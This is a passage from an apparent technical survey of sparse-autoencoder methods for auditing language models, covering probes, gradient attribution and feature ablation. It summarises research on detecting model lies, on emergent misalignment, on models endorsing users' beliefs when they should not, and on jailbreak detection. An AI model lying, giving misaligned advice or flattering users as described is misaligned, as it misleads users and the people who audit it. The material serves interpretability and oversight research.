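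A fair comparison gives each method the same model, layer, tokens and labelled examples, and the same tuning effort. Trying more probes for one method and keeping the best can easily bias the result. Suppose an auditor tries 20 SAE probes that all have a true AUC of 0.80, and chance shifts each measured AUC independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 20 will score about 0.84 on average, so a single raw-activation probe with the same true AUC will seem about 0.04 worse.

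### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to avoid this problem. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For most experiments, they used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

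For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and then measured that method's AUC on separate test data. They did this once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without. The difference between the two test AUCs is how much SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods and must choose one without seeing the test results.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored highest in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful features might keep a probe from fitting noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, SAE probes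 gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

They also changed the test prompts on eight datasets, and the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the changed prompts. One dataset asked whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best feature had an accurate label but covered less than the label suggested. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

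An auditor can look for flaws in a dataset by checking what activates either an SAE feature or an ordinary probe, though this task had looked like a better use for SAEs. In a collection of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about authorship. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

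A grammar dataset gave a more mixed result. One feature and the logistic regression probe both flagged ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature matched the vote much more often than the probe did, possibly because the SAE had learned the feature without labels, while the probe had learned from the faulty ones.

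The choice of baseline also changed the result. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the raw-activation probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. It fell to 8.7% when they added a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily. More than half of the apparent advantage came from giving only the SAE probes access to the whole text.

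### Lies and tool calls

Two comparisons from 2026 use tasks closer to an audit. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained lie detectors on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, once on raw activations and once on 131,072 SAE features from the same layer. The training data contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the test sets contained four other kinds of lie. As an upper bound, the researchers also trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question that asked the model whether it had just been deceptive. The table gives the AUCs for logistic regression:

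| Kind of lie | Raw, trained on other lies | SAE, trained on other lies | Raw, upper bound | SAE, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

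Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of readout perform similarly. The similarity means little in the first two columns of figures, where most of the scores are close to chance or below it. In the last row, both detectors tend to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The upper-bound columns are more informative because there is a signal to detect, and the SAE preserves nearly all of it. But a probe with access to 131,072 features may spread its weight over many of them, so these scores don't show that any one feature represents lying. The study covers a single layer of this model and reports no significance tests.

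In the tool-use study *Beyond the Black Box*, probes on raw activations did better than probes on SAE features on new examples from the training source. The raw probes correctly classified whether a step required a tool 81.0% of the time in Gemma 3 27B and 81.8% in GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 71.4% and 75.3% for the SAE probes. On a different benchmark, the raw probe did better for Gemma (81.9% against 77.7%), but the SAE probe did better for GPT-OSS (87.6% against 84.7%). The comparison was imperfect because the GPT-OSS probes were tested on slightly different numbers of steps and the SAE probe used only 200 selected features.

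The paper's reason for accepting the lower accuracy is that an auditor can look up the features behind a warning. The strongest features for tool need had labels such as "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences". These labels fit requests that need a calculator or a financial database, but an auditor can learn little from them about how the model decides to call a tool.

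The probe's errors also suggest that it tracks whether the task needs a tool rather than whether the model decides to call one. Its training labels recorded only the need. The GPT-OSS probe correctly flagged 74% of held-out steps that needed a tool. In a separate run, the model failed to call a tool on about a third of such steps, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of those failures. If it tracked the model's choice, it should have flagged far fewer of them. The probe is therefore useful for detecting missed calls but poor at explaining why the model missed them.

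The researchers also set the top ten features to zero, which reversed 4 of 10 classifications by the GPT-OSS probe. But they changed only the probe's input, so the test shows what the probe relies on, not what drives the model's decisions.

### Why studies disagree

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a classification study by Gallifant and colleagues that favored SAEs. It combined SAE features across tokens but compared them with raw activations from the last token only. The whole-text baseline in the 113-dataset study suggests that the advantage may have come from combining tokens rather than from the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against accepting this explanation too quickly, because both studies tried combining tokens and they also differed in their models, data, feature selection and classifiers. Finding out which difference matters would require holding the model,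 layer, data, labels and tuning budget fixed and varying the rest one at a time. Until someone does that, published results for or against SAEs apply to the whole procedure, not to the dictionary alone.

The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe on the same number of labels when the auditor can already name the target. It describes an SAE as more worthwhile when the auditor can reuse its features across many questions or needs to discover something new.

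### Features that match expert annotations

The strongest evidence for SAE features as descriptions comes from medicine. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used an SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to describe the protocols of planned clinical trials. Shen compared the SAE's 65,536 features with the activation's 4,096 neurons and with 65,536 random directions, both from the same layer. All three methods kept about the same small fraction of units active on each token.

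In the first test, Shen took 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse, that experts had marked in the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, he picked the single best unit on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the unit detects most of the true cases with few false alarms. In the second test, a language model named each unit that a trial-completion probe had selected, and another model, given only the name, had to pick out the passages that activated the unit.

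| Test | SAE features | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 | 58 of 167 | 5 of 167 | 19 of 167 |
| Names that identify the strongest passages | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Names that also identify weaker passages | 25% | 7% | 4% |

The first test favored the SAE over the neurons, because it had sixteen times as many features as there were neurons. It had no such advantage over the random directions, yet it detected three times as many attributes as they did. This gap is much wider than the one between trained SAEs and the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, probably in part because those baselines were partly trained, while Shen's random directions were untrained. Even so, for 109 of the 167 attributes, no single SAE feature was a good detector.

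Shen also reports that using the SAE costs no accuracy in predicting how trials turn out. This is true of one of the two SAE probes in the study. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing scores 50%:

| Prediction | Raw activations | SAE feature strengths | SAE features as present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial ends early | 70.4% | 69.3% | 64.8% |
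| Trial is long | 74.4% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Serious adverse events | 81.0% | 80.3% | 75.6% |
| Trial is large | 72.1% | 74.1% | 64.0% |

The differences between the first two columns are within sampling error. But the probe on feature strengths spreads its weight so widely that its five largest contributions account for only 2–3% of a prediction. Shen therefore takes the explanations from the probe in the last column, which is five to eight points less accurate than raw activations on three of the four tasks. That probe also used a shorter part of each protocol, so the need for readable explanations may not account for all of the lost accuracy.

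The readable explanations can still be wrong in individual cases. For one rectal cancer trial, the probe listed a feature named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", but the passage that activated it most was "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

The study's "audit" also differs from an audit of a model's decision. Shen gave a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the list of detected concepts and their past association with trial outcomes. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 9.6 to 12 points across five tasks. When Shen reversed the stated associations, its accuracy fell below its original level, though on one task the fall was within sampling error. DeepSeek used the list it was given, but the list does not explain the answers it gave without one.

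### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse than other methods when researchers use them to detect a concept named in advance or steer a model towards it, but do well when researchers use them to find concepts that weren't specified in advance. In one project of the second kind, which several of them had worked on, an SAE trained on numerical representations of news headlines found features that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline. A language model then turned these features into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those produced using topic models, word sequences or a language model prompted directly.

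They argue that labelled examples already define what a probe should detect, so an SAE that has lost some information can only do worse. Without labels, a probe can't be trained, but an SAE still supplies a list of candidates short enough to search and precise enough to be useful. Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery, because the researcher can check each candidate afterwards. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a similar advantage of SAEs, which is that they can separate several properties that contribute to a distinction, while a probe yields one direction for the whole distinction.

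In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority, partly because of the results of its attempt to detect harmful requests. The team trained probes on ordinary requests and some jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), then tested them on other datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. Probes on the model's raw activations were almost perfect on the new prompts. Probes on a few SAE features did nearly as well on familiar prompts but worse on the new ones, where the team had predicted they would do better.

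Samuel Marks, one of the developers of SHIFT, replied that this experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. The DeepMind team came to share some of this doubt about what an ideal SAE should achieve. But one of its members answered that a clear performance gap, unlike a small one, still suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

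The team labelled a request harmful whether or not the model complied, so the experiment compared how well the two methods recognised a property of the input. This is another reason not to read it as a failed audit. A commenter on the announcement suggested predicting whether the model would refuse, which would be closer to what an auditor needs.

Marks accepts that simple baselines have weakened the case for SAEs. His examples include probes that find the same flaws in a dataset, the deletion of gendered words in the SHIFT experiment, and a semantic search that did well in an auditing game. But he attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in cases where the auditor knows what to worry about but has no data that isolates it. For example, a model might report what it believes to be correct or what it thinks the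 user believes, and the answers would be the same on most questions. A probe can't learn the difference from examples in which the two always agree. An auditor who could read the features might still tell them apart and remove the unwanted one, as SHIFT did with gender.

This is a case of acting on a known concept, so Marks disagrees with Peng and colleagues about where SAEs are useful. The evidence for Marks's position is thin, and he says the success of word deletion made him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder tasks. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, because an auditor willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put some of it into collecting data that separates the two explanations.

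### What discovery leaves to be tested

Searching a whole dictionary for features that match a behaviour doesn't remove the confounds described in earlier sections, and it adds chance matches. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, about 66 would pass a significance test at the 0.001 level even if none were related to the behaviour. Testing on new cases removes most of these chance matches, but not the features that detect a confounding word or layout.

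In the headline example from Peng and colleagues, the researcher checks whether the concept predicts engagement in other headlines, which is still a correlation. In another of their examples, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet, and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. The researchers changed the model's internal state to confirm that it was planning the rhyme. Unlike the headline check, this kind of check addresses what the model uses.

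The division of labour can still work well for an auditor. If an SAE suggests that the bank's model reacts to mentions of overdrafts, the auditor now knows which concept to test and can do so with matched pairs of applications, without using the SAE again. A false lead then takes some time to check but doesn't end up in the audit's conclusions.

Later tests can't recover a signal if the dictionary has no feature for it. A probe trained to separate refusals from approvals can help detect such a gap. If the probe predicts decisions on new, comparable applications much better than the best SAE features do, the activation holds relevant information that those features don't capture, and the auditor should keep looking.

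While preparing their data, the DeepMind team noticed that a question-mark feature separated harmless requests from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They point out that an SAE on a different model could have revealed this equally well, since the finding was about the data. As another easy control, an auditor can therefore run a different model's SAE over the loan applications. If its features separate refusals from approvals just as well, the finding could have come from the applications alone. The bank's model may still use the property, but the readout is not evidence that it does.

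## Ranking features by their effect on the output

An SAE trained on another model can show what the loan applications contain, but not how the bank's model would respond if one of its own features changed. That response depends on the layers that come after the feature in the bank's model. An auditor who has that model's weights can take those layers into account when choosing which features to examine.

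Auditors usually choose features by comparing each feature's strength in two groups of cases, such as refused and approved applications, and keeping those that differ most. Attribution instead ranks features by an estimate of how much the output would change if the feature changed, and the two rankings can have little in common.

### Estimating an effect from a gradient

Let *M* be a number that summarises the model's output, such as the logit for "refuse" minus the logit for "approve". With the prompt fixed, *M* depends on the activation **x** at the SAE's layer. For a small edit **δ**, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

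$$M(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-M(\mathbf{x})\approx\nabla M(\mathbf{x})\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The gradient ∇*M* records how fast *M* changes as each number in the activation increases. Ablating feature *i* subtracts its strength times its direction, so **δ** = −*f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ and the estimated change is

$$A_i=-f_i\,(\nabla M\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives ∇*M* for the whole activation. Each feature then needs only one more vector multiplication. Ablating the features directly would take a separate model run for each one, which is too much computation for a dictionary of two million features.

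Suppose four features have these values in the bank's model:

| Feature | Average strength on approvals | Strength on one refusal | Gradient along its direction | Estimated change from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 9 | 9 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Long form | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Foreign address | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Sorting by strength puts "loan application" first, and sorting by the difference from approvals puts "long form" first. By gradient alone, "foreign address" ranks first, because it would push the model strongly towards refusal, but it is absent from this application. By attribution, "missed payment" ranks first, because it is both active and influential here.

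### Saturation and large edits

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole edit. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^−*m*), where *m* is the margin between the two logits. On one application, the missed-payment feature contributes 8 to the margin and everything else contributes −2, for a total of 6. Ablating the feature lowers the probability of refusal from 99.8% to 11.9%. But the curve is almost flat at a margin of 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution predicts a fall of only 2 percentage points.

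Attribution can also overestimate an effect. At a margin of 0, the slope is 0.25, so attribution predicts that adding 8 to the margin will raise the probability by 200 percentage points.

Using the margin itself as *M* would give the exact answer in both cases. However, similar curves occur inside the network, for example in attention, where choosing another output measure doesn't help. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this error by adding the next term of the expansion:

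$$M(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-M(\mathbf{x})=\nabla M\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}H\boldsymbol{\delta}+\text{remainder}$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The reliability score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A score far below 1 suggests the attribution is accurate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the saturated example the score is about 4, so the auditor would know to distrust the result.

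Adding the second term corrects part of the error. For a large edit, Zhang and Wang divide the path into equal steps and recalculate both terms at the start of each one. Applied to the example, these methods give:

| Method | Change in the probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Attribution | −0.02 |
| With the second term, one step | −0.10 |
| With the second term, five steps | −0.92 |
| Actual ablation | −0.88 |

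Each component needs its own correction, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Zhang and Wang therefore rank all components by attribution first and correct only the estimates with a poor reliability score. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

Zhang and Wang tested neurons and attention heads and found that most of the error came from the layers after the edited component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They did not test SAE features, but an ablated feature's contribution passes through the same later layers, so ablating features should produce the same kind of error.

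### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

OpenAI has used attribution to look for the causes of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. In an earlier OpenAI study, Wang and others (2025) selected the features whose activations differed most before and after the harmful training, then steered with each one and had a language model grade the results. Steering with every feature would have taken too much compute, so any influential feature missed in the first step was never tested. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

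Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution for the first step and needed only the misbehaving model. They gave it prompts to which it sometimes responded well and sometimes badly, and collected one completion of each kind for the same prompt. For each completion, they estimated how much feature *i* had contributed at prompt token *t*:

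$$A_{i,t}=-(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **g**ₜ is the gradient of the completion's loss, which is lower when the completion is more probable, and **x̄** is the average activation over many prompts. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation were set to its average along the feature's direction. It doesn't use the SAE's encoder and includes everything that lies along **d**ᵢ, so a feature can rank highly even on a prompt where the readout lists it as inactive.

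The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so the prompt's activations are the same for both completions. If **g**′ₜ is the gradient for the good completion, the difference in attribution is

$$\Delta A_{i,t}=-\big((\mathbf{g}_t-\mathbf{g}'_t)\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Suppose a feature for health questions has an attribution of 3.0 for the bad answer and 2.9 for the good one, because both answers are about health. The difference is only 0.1, so this feature ranks below one with attributions of 0.6 and −0.4, which has a difference of 1.0. Averaging the differences over many pairs reduces the influence of any single prompt.

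Pairing can also identify features that comparing activations across repeated answers would miss. A feature read from the prompt has the same strength whichever answer follows, so its AUC is 0.50, but its estimated effect on the two answers can still differ. Attribution therefore gives evidence about whether changing the feature would change the choice, rather than whether the feature varies with the choice. Pairing does not remove every confound, however. If bad answers tend to be blunter or shorter than good ones, features that promote bluntness or brevity will also score highly.

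For the first case study, the researchers used a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information and that had become more broadly misaligned. They took the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution across 35 pairs of completions. Many of these features had directions that pointed to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral" in the model's vocabulary. To check the ranking, the researchers suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and amplified it in a separate, well-behaved one, then had GPT-5 grade the answers. For the second study, they collected 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

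In both studies, steering one of these 100 features was more likely to change the behaviour than steering one of the 100 whose activations differed most, and the average change was larger. But the activation ranking compared the misbehaving model with a different model, whereas the attribution ranking compared answers from the same model. The result therefore favours the new procedure as a whole, but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from attribution.

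One feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. Amplifying it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature in either ranking. GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most strongly as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. When the researchers amplified it, the model's writing became aggressive and incendiary, so they named it the "provocative" feature. An auditor who had only GPT-5's description would have had little reason to connect the feature with bad health advice or undue agreement.

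The feature's contribution to the original answers is less clear. Amplifying it could make almost any model write things that a grader would call misaligned. Its high attribution on the model's own completions suggests a more specific role, but both kinds of bad answer may share an exaggerated tone that the feature promotes. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the health advice became accurate, as well as calmer, would help separate these explanations.

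### Why activations and outputs don't determine an edit's effect

Guo and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, in general, no statistic computed from activations and outputs can determine the effect of an edit.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *x*₂ is zero on every prompt an auditor has collected. One model's output is *x*₁ and another's is *x*₁ + 5*x*₂. The two models behave identically on these prompts, so every correlation, AUC and probe is the same for both. Adding 1 to *x*₂ raises the second model's output by 5 but doesn't change the first's.

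Real audits can come close to this situation. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the prompts in each group had the same task, answer and length. The activations in such a group vary along at most ten independent directions, in a space with thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. Larger groups would cover more directions. The proposition also covers models that no realistic training would produce, so it rules out a guarantee that correlations are reliable but doesn't show that they usually mislead. An auditor who has the model's weights can compute the gradient along a direction the prompts don't cover.

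The same study compares attribution with the change that a linear probe implies. If the probe's slope is 2 and an edit lowers the feature's score by 3, the implied change is −6. Theorem 1 divides the gap between the two figures into three terms:

$$\text{probe-implied change}-\text{attribution}=S+O-C$$

*S* (the Stein residual) comes from a curved response, *O* (the omitted-variable term) from other properties that move with the feature, and *C* (the edit–gradient covariance) from edits that vary in size along with the model's sensitivity. The paper gives a small example of each:

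| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | *x* is −1 or 1 | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *O* | *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal | *x*₂ | Add 1 to *x*₁ | 1 | 0 |
| *C* | *x* is 0 or 2 | *x*²/4 | Set *x* to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the row for *S*, the probe fits a straight line with a slope of 1 through the two observed points, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. In the row for *O*, the probe attributes the effect of *x*₂ to *x*₁. An SAE can create the same problem by splitting one concept into several features that activate together.

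The row for *C* resembles ablation, which makes a larger edit where a feature is stronger. In this row, the output is also more sensitive where the edit is larger, and the probe's average doesn't account for that correlation. The probe's estimate still happens to match the real effect. Setting *x* to 0 lowers the output by 1 on one input and by 0 on the other, an average of 0.5. Attribution gives twice the real effect because the slope falls during the edit. A gap between a probe and attribution is therefore not always an error in the probe.

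In practice, attribution did much better than a statistical ranking. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked 39 features by how closely their activations were related to the probability of the correct answer in such prompts. Ablating the top feature changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter the size. The gradient predicted both changes closely. The rule for choosing this prompt required attribution to do better on the task, so the example illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

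The broader test covered four models and tasks such as recalling facts, copying and arithmetic. When ablating a single feature had any effect, attribution correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored worse than guessing because it used only the last token, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. In the Gemma models, about half the features they tested were never active at that token. Probes that averaged over all tokens included these features, but still disagreed with attribution about the direction of the effect in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model.

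Attribution became less reliable as the edits grew. When the researchers steered by an amount equal to a feature's highest observed strength, attribution still predicted the direction of the effect in at least 93% of cases. At five times that amount, the error was more than half the size of the estimate in 39–74% of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers had chosen the features. Attribution is therefore a better guide to which features matter at their normal strength than to the effects of amplifying them as strongly as steering experiments often do.

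Adding up the estimated effects of single features can also mispredict their combined effect. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed attributions of two sets of ten features implied that ablating either set would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a related result for steering Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 features. A measure of how well the predictions ranked the combinations rose from 0.59 to 0.78 when the predictions included interactions between pairs of features.

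The most useful comparison for an auditor is between attribution and the usual ranking by differences in average activation. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features by each method and ablated them on new prompts. Ablating the features chosen by attribution changed the answer's probability more in 24 of 28 combinations of model and task, but the overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On Gemma 2 2B, the two methods were about equal. Attribution had a clearer advantage over ranking by correlation, and its features had a larger effect in all 28 combinations.

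### Features that recognise input and features that promote output

Attribution describes a feature's effect on particular prompts, while a label is supposed to describe the feature in general. The input and output scores of Arad and colleagues showed that what activates a feature often differs from what it promotes. Their output score uses a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They amplify the feature and look at the 20 tokens its direction points to most strongly in the vocabulary. If the best-ranked of these tokens has rank *r* and probability *p*, and the vocabulary contains *V* tokens, they calculate

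$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The output score is *P* after amplification minus *P* before amplification. A high score is good evidence that the feature promotes those tokens, but a low score is weaker evidence that the feature has no effect, because it may act only in certain contexts or may promote other tokens.

Even the few features with both high input and high output scores can be misleading. One feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "contact", with an input score of 0.87. Amplifying it makes the model write "lenses", which often follows "contact", as though the model had just read that word. The label "contact" is accurate for the input but doesn't describe this effect.

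Filtering out features with low output scores also improved steering, but by less than the reported factor of two to three. That factor comes from comparing the filtered features with another group's published results on AxBench, a steering benchmark. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the published SAE score was 0.14 out of 2. Arad and colleagues obtained 0.39 without filtering and 0.47 with it, so most of the gain at that layer came from other differences between the experiments. At layer 20, filtering had a larger effect, raising their score from 0.29 to 0.55.

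SAEs with more accurate labels aren't much better for steering either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE on how well its labels predicted when features would activate and how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, which means the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation dropped to about zero. They compared whole SAEs, so the result doesn't show how far to trust the label of any one feature, but a good average label score can't replace measuring the features' effects.

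### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look for a feature's role without running text through the model. They multiply the feature's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, to find which tokens would activate it. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the output matrix to find which tokens it promotes. If the highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group, such as variants of "http", the feature has a clear link to a word.

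In Gemma 2, such features are common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. On average, about a quarter of features promote a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on the researchers' thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two roles are more clearly separated by layer. Features that recognise particular tokens are common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network, while features that promote particular tokens increase with depth to over half of all features in the last layer. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, which may be why the two kinds of feature are distributed similarly across its layers.

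Features with no clear link to a word can still have a specific function. Liu and Deng also multiplied each feature's direction by the weights of the next attention layer to see whether the feature affects which earlier tokens the model attends to or how much attention its own token receives. They then ablated the features they had identified this way. For features that direct a token's attention to earlier tokens, the median effect on that attention was at least 43 times as large as for comparable features without this role. The tests used the text on which each feature was strongest and measured only the predicted effect on attention, so they don't show how much these features affect the final output.

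In the bank's model, a feature might be active on the line that states an applicant's income and cause later tokens to attend to that figure. A label based on activating texts would probably be "income" for high and low earners alike. The label would be correct but would leave out the feature's role in helping the model find the number, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that stronger activation means a higher income.

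### One feature with different effects in different contexts

Labels for a feature's effect can also be unreliable, because the effect may differ from one prompt to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active. They recorded the changes in the logits of all possible next tokens as a vector for each removal, then measured whether a feature's vectors pointed in the same direction across contexts.

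They distinguish two kinds of feature by an analogy with programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, so its effect should depend on which word is copied. Removing such a feature might lower the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

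The researchers selected pointer-like features for four tasks in three SAEs, which gave 239 cases. Three had a consistent direction of effect, three varied within a small set of directions, and the other 233 were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns. Consistent directions were even rarer among value-like features: 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had one. But between 14% and 36% of these features, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

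A feature can have an important effect on the output even if that effect is inconsistent. In a task that required the model to find a cue in the prompt and give the matching label, removing nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. Labeling these pointer-like features by the words they promote would therefore miss what they do, and labeling them from any single prompt that activates them might too.

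These results come from one layer of one small model, and the test behind them is stricter than most audits need. Hoang and colleagues compare changes across the entire vocabulary, while an auditor may care about only two possible answers. Suppose removing a feature changes the logits of three tokens by (1, 3, 0) on one application and by (1, 0, 3) on another. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.1, but the first token's logit rises by 1 both times. If that token is "approve" and the logit of "refuse" doesn't change, removing the feature has the same effect on the decision in both cases.

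The auditor can check this by recording the change in the margin on each application where the feature is active. If removing the feature lowers the margin by 2 on 40 applications and raises it by 2 on another 40, the average change is zero even though the feature affects the margin on all 80. Ranking features by the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, would keep this one on the list, and comparing the two groups could show what reverses its effect.

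## Removing or adding features to test whether the model uses them

Attribution only estimates a feature's effect. To measure it, an auditor has to change the feature inside the bank's model and let the model finish its answer.

### The procedure

The auditor first uses half of the applications to choose which features to test, for instance those with the highest attribution scores, and then runs the test on the other half.

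Ablation then subtracts the contribution of every feature in the chosen set *S* from the activation:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S}f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Subtracting a feature's contribution from the activation leaves everything else in it unchanged, including the reconstruction error, the part the SAE fails to rebuild. Another method sets the chosen features to zero and replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this also removes the reconstruction error, so the measured effect combines the loss of the features with the loss of the error. Suppose an application has a margin of 2 in favour of refusal, with 0.8 coming from the SAE's features and 1.2 from the error. Subtracting a feature that contributes 0.5 lowers the margin to 1.5. Using the edited reconstruction lowers it to 0.3, which makes the feature's effect look more than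 three times as large as it is.

For comparison, the auditor removes random sets of features of the same size. These sets should contain features active on the test prompts, as in the multiple-choice study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, because removing an inactive feature does nothing. Matching the amount of damage also helps. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines attempts to stop a model from leaking personal data, such as email addresses, by suppressing SAE features. It compares these edits with random ones that leave the model's text similarly coherent, since a model that writes badly may leak fewer addresses for that reason alone.

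The auditor also has to check that the model still gives a usable answer. If the model writes nonsense instead of "refuse", it hasn't decided to approve the loan. Both the number of changes and the direction of each one matter, as an experiment with a truth probe shows.

### A truth probe and the model's answers

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Even under this instruction, an existing truth probe, applied at layer 20 to the last token of the prompt, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers wanted to know whether the SAE features that the probe weights most are also the ones that affect the model's answer.

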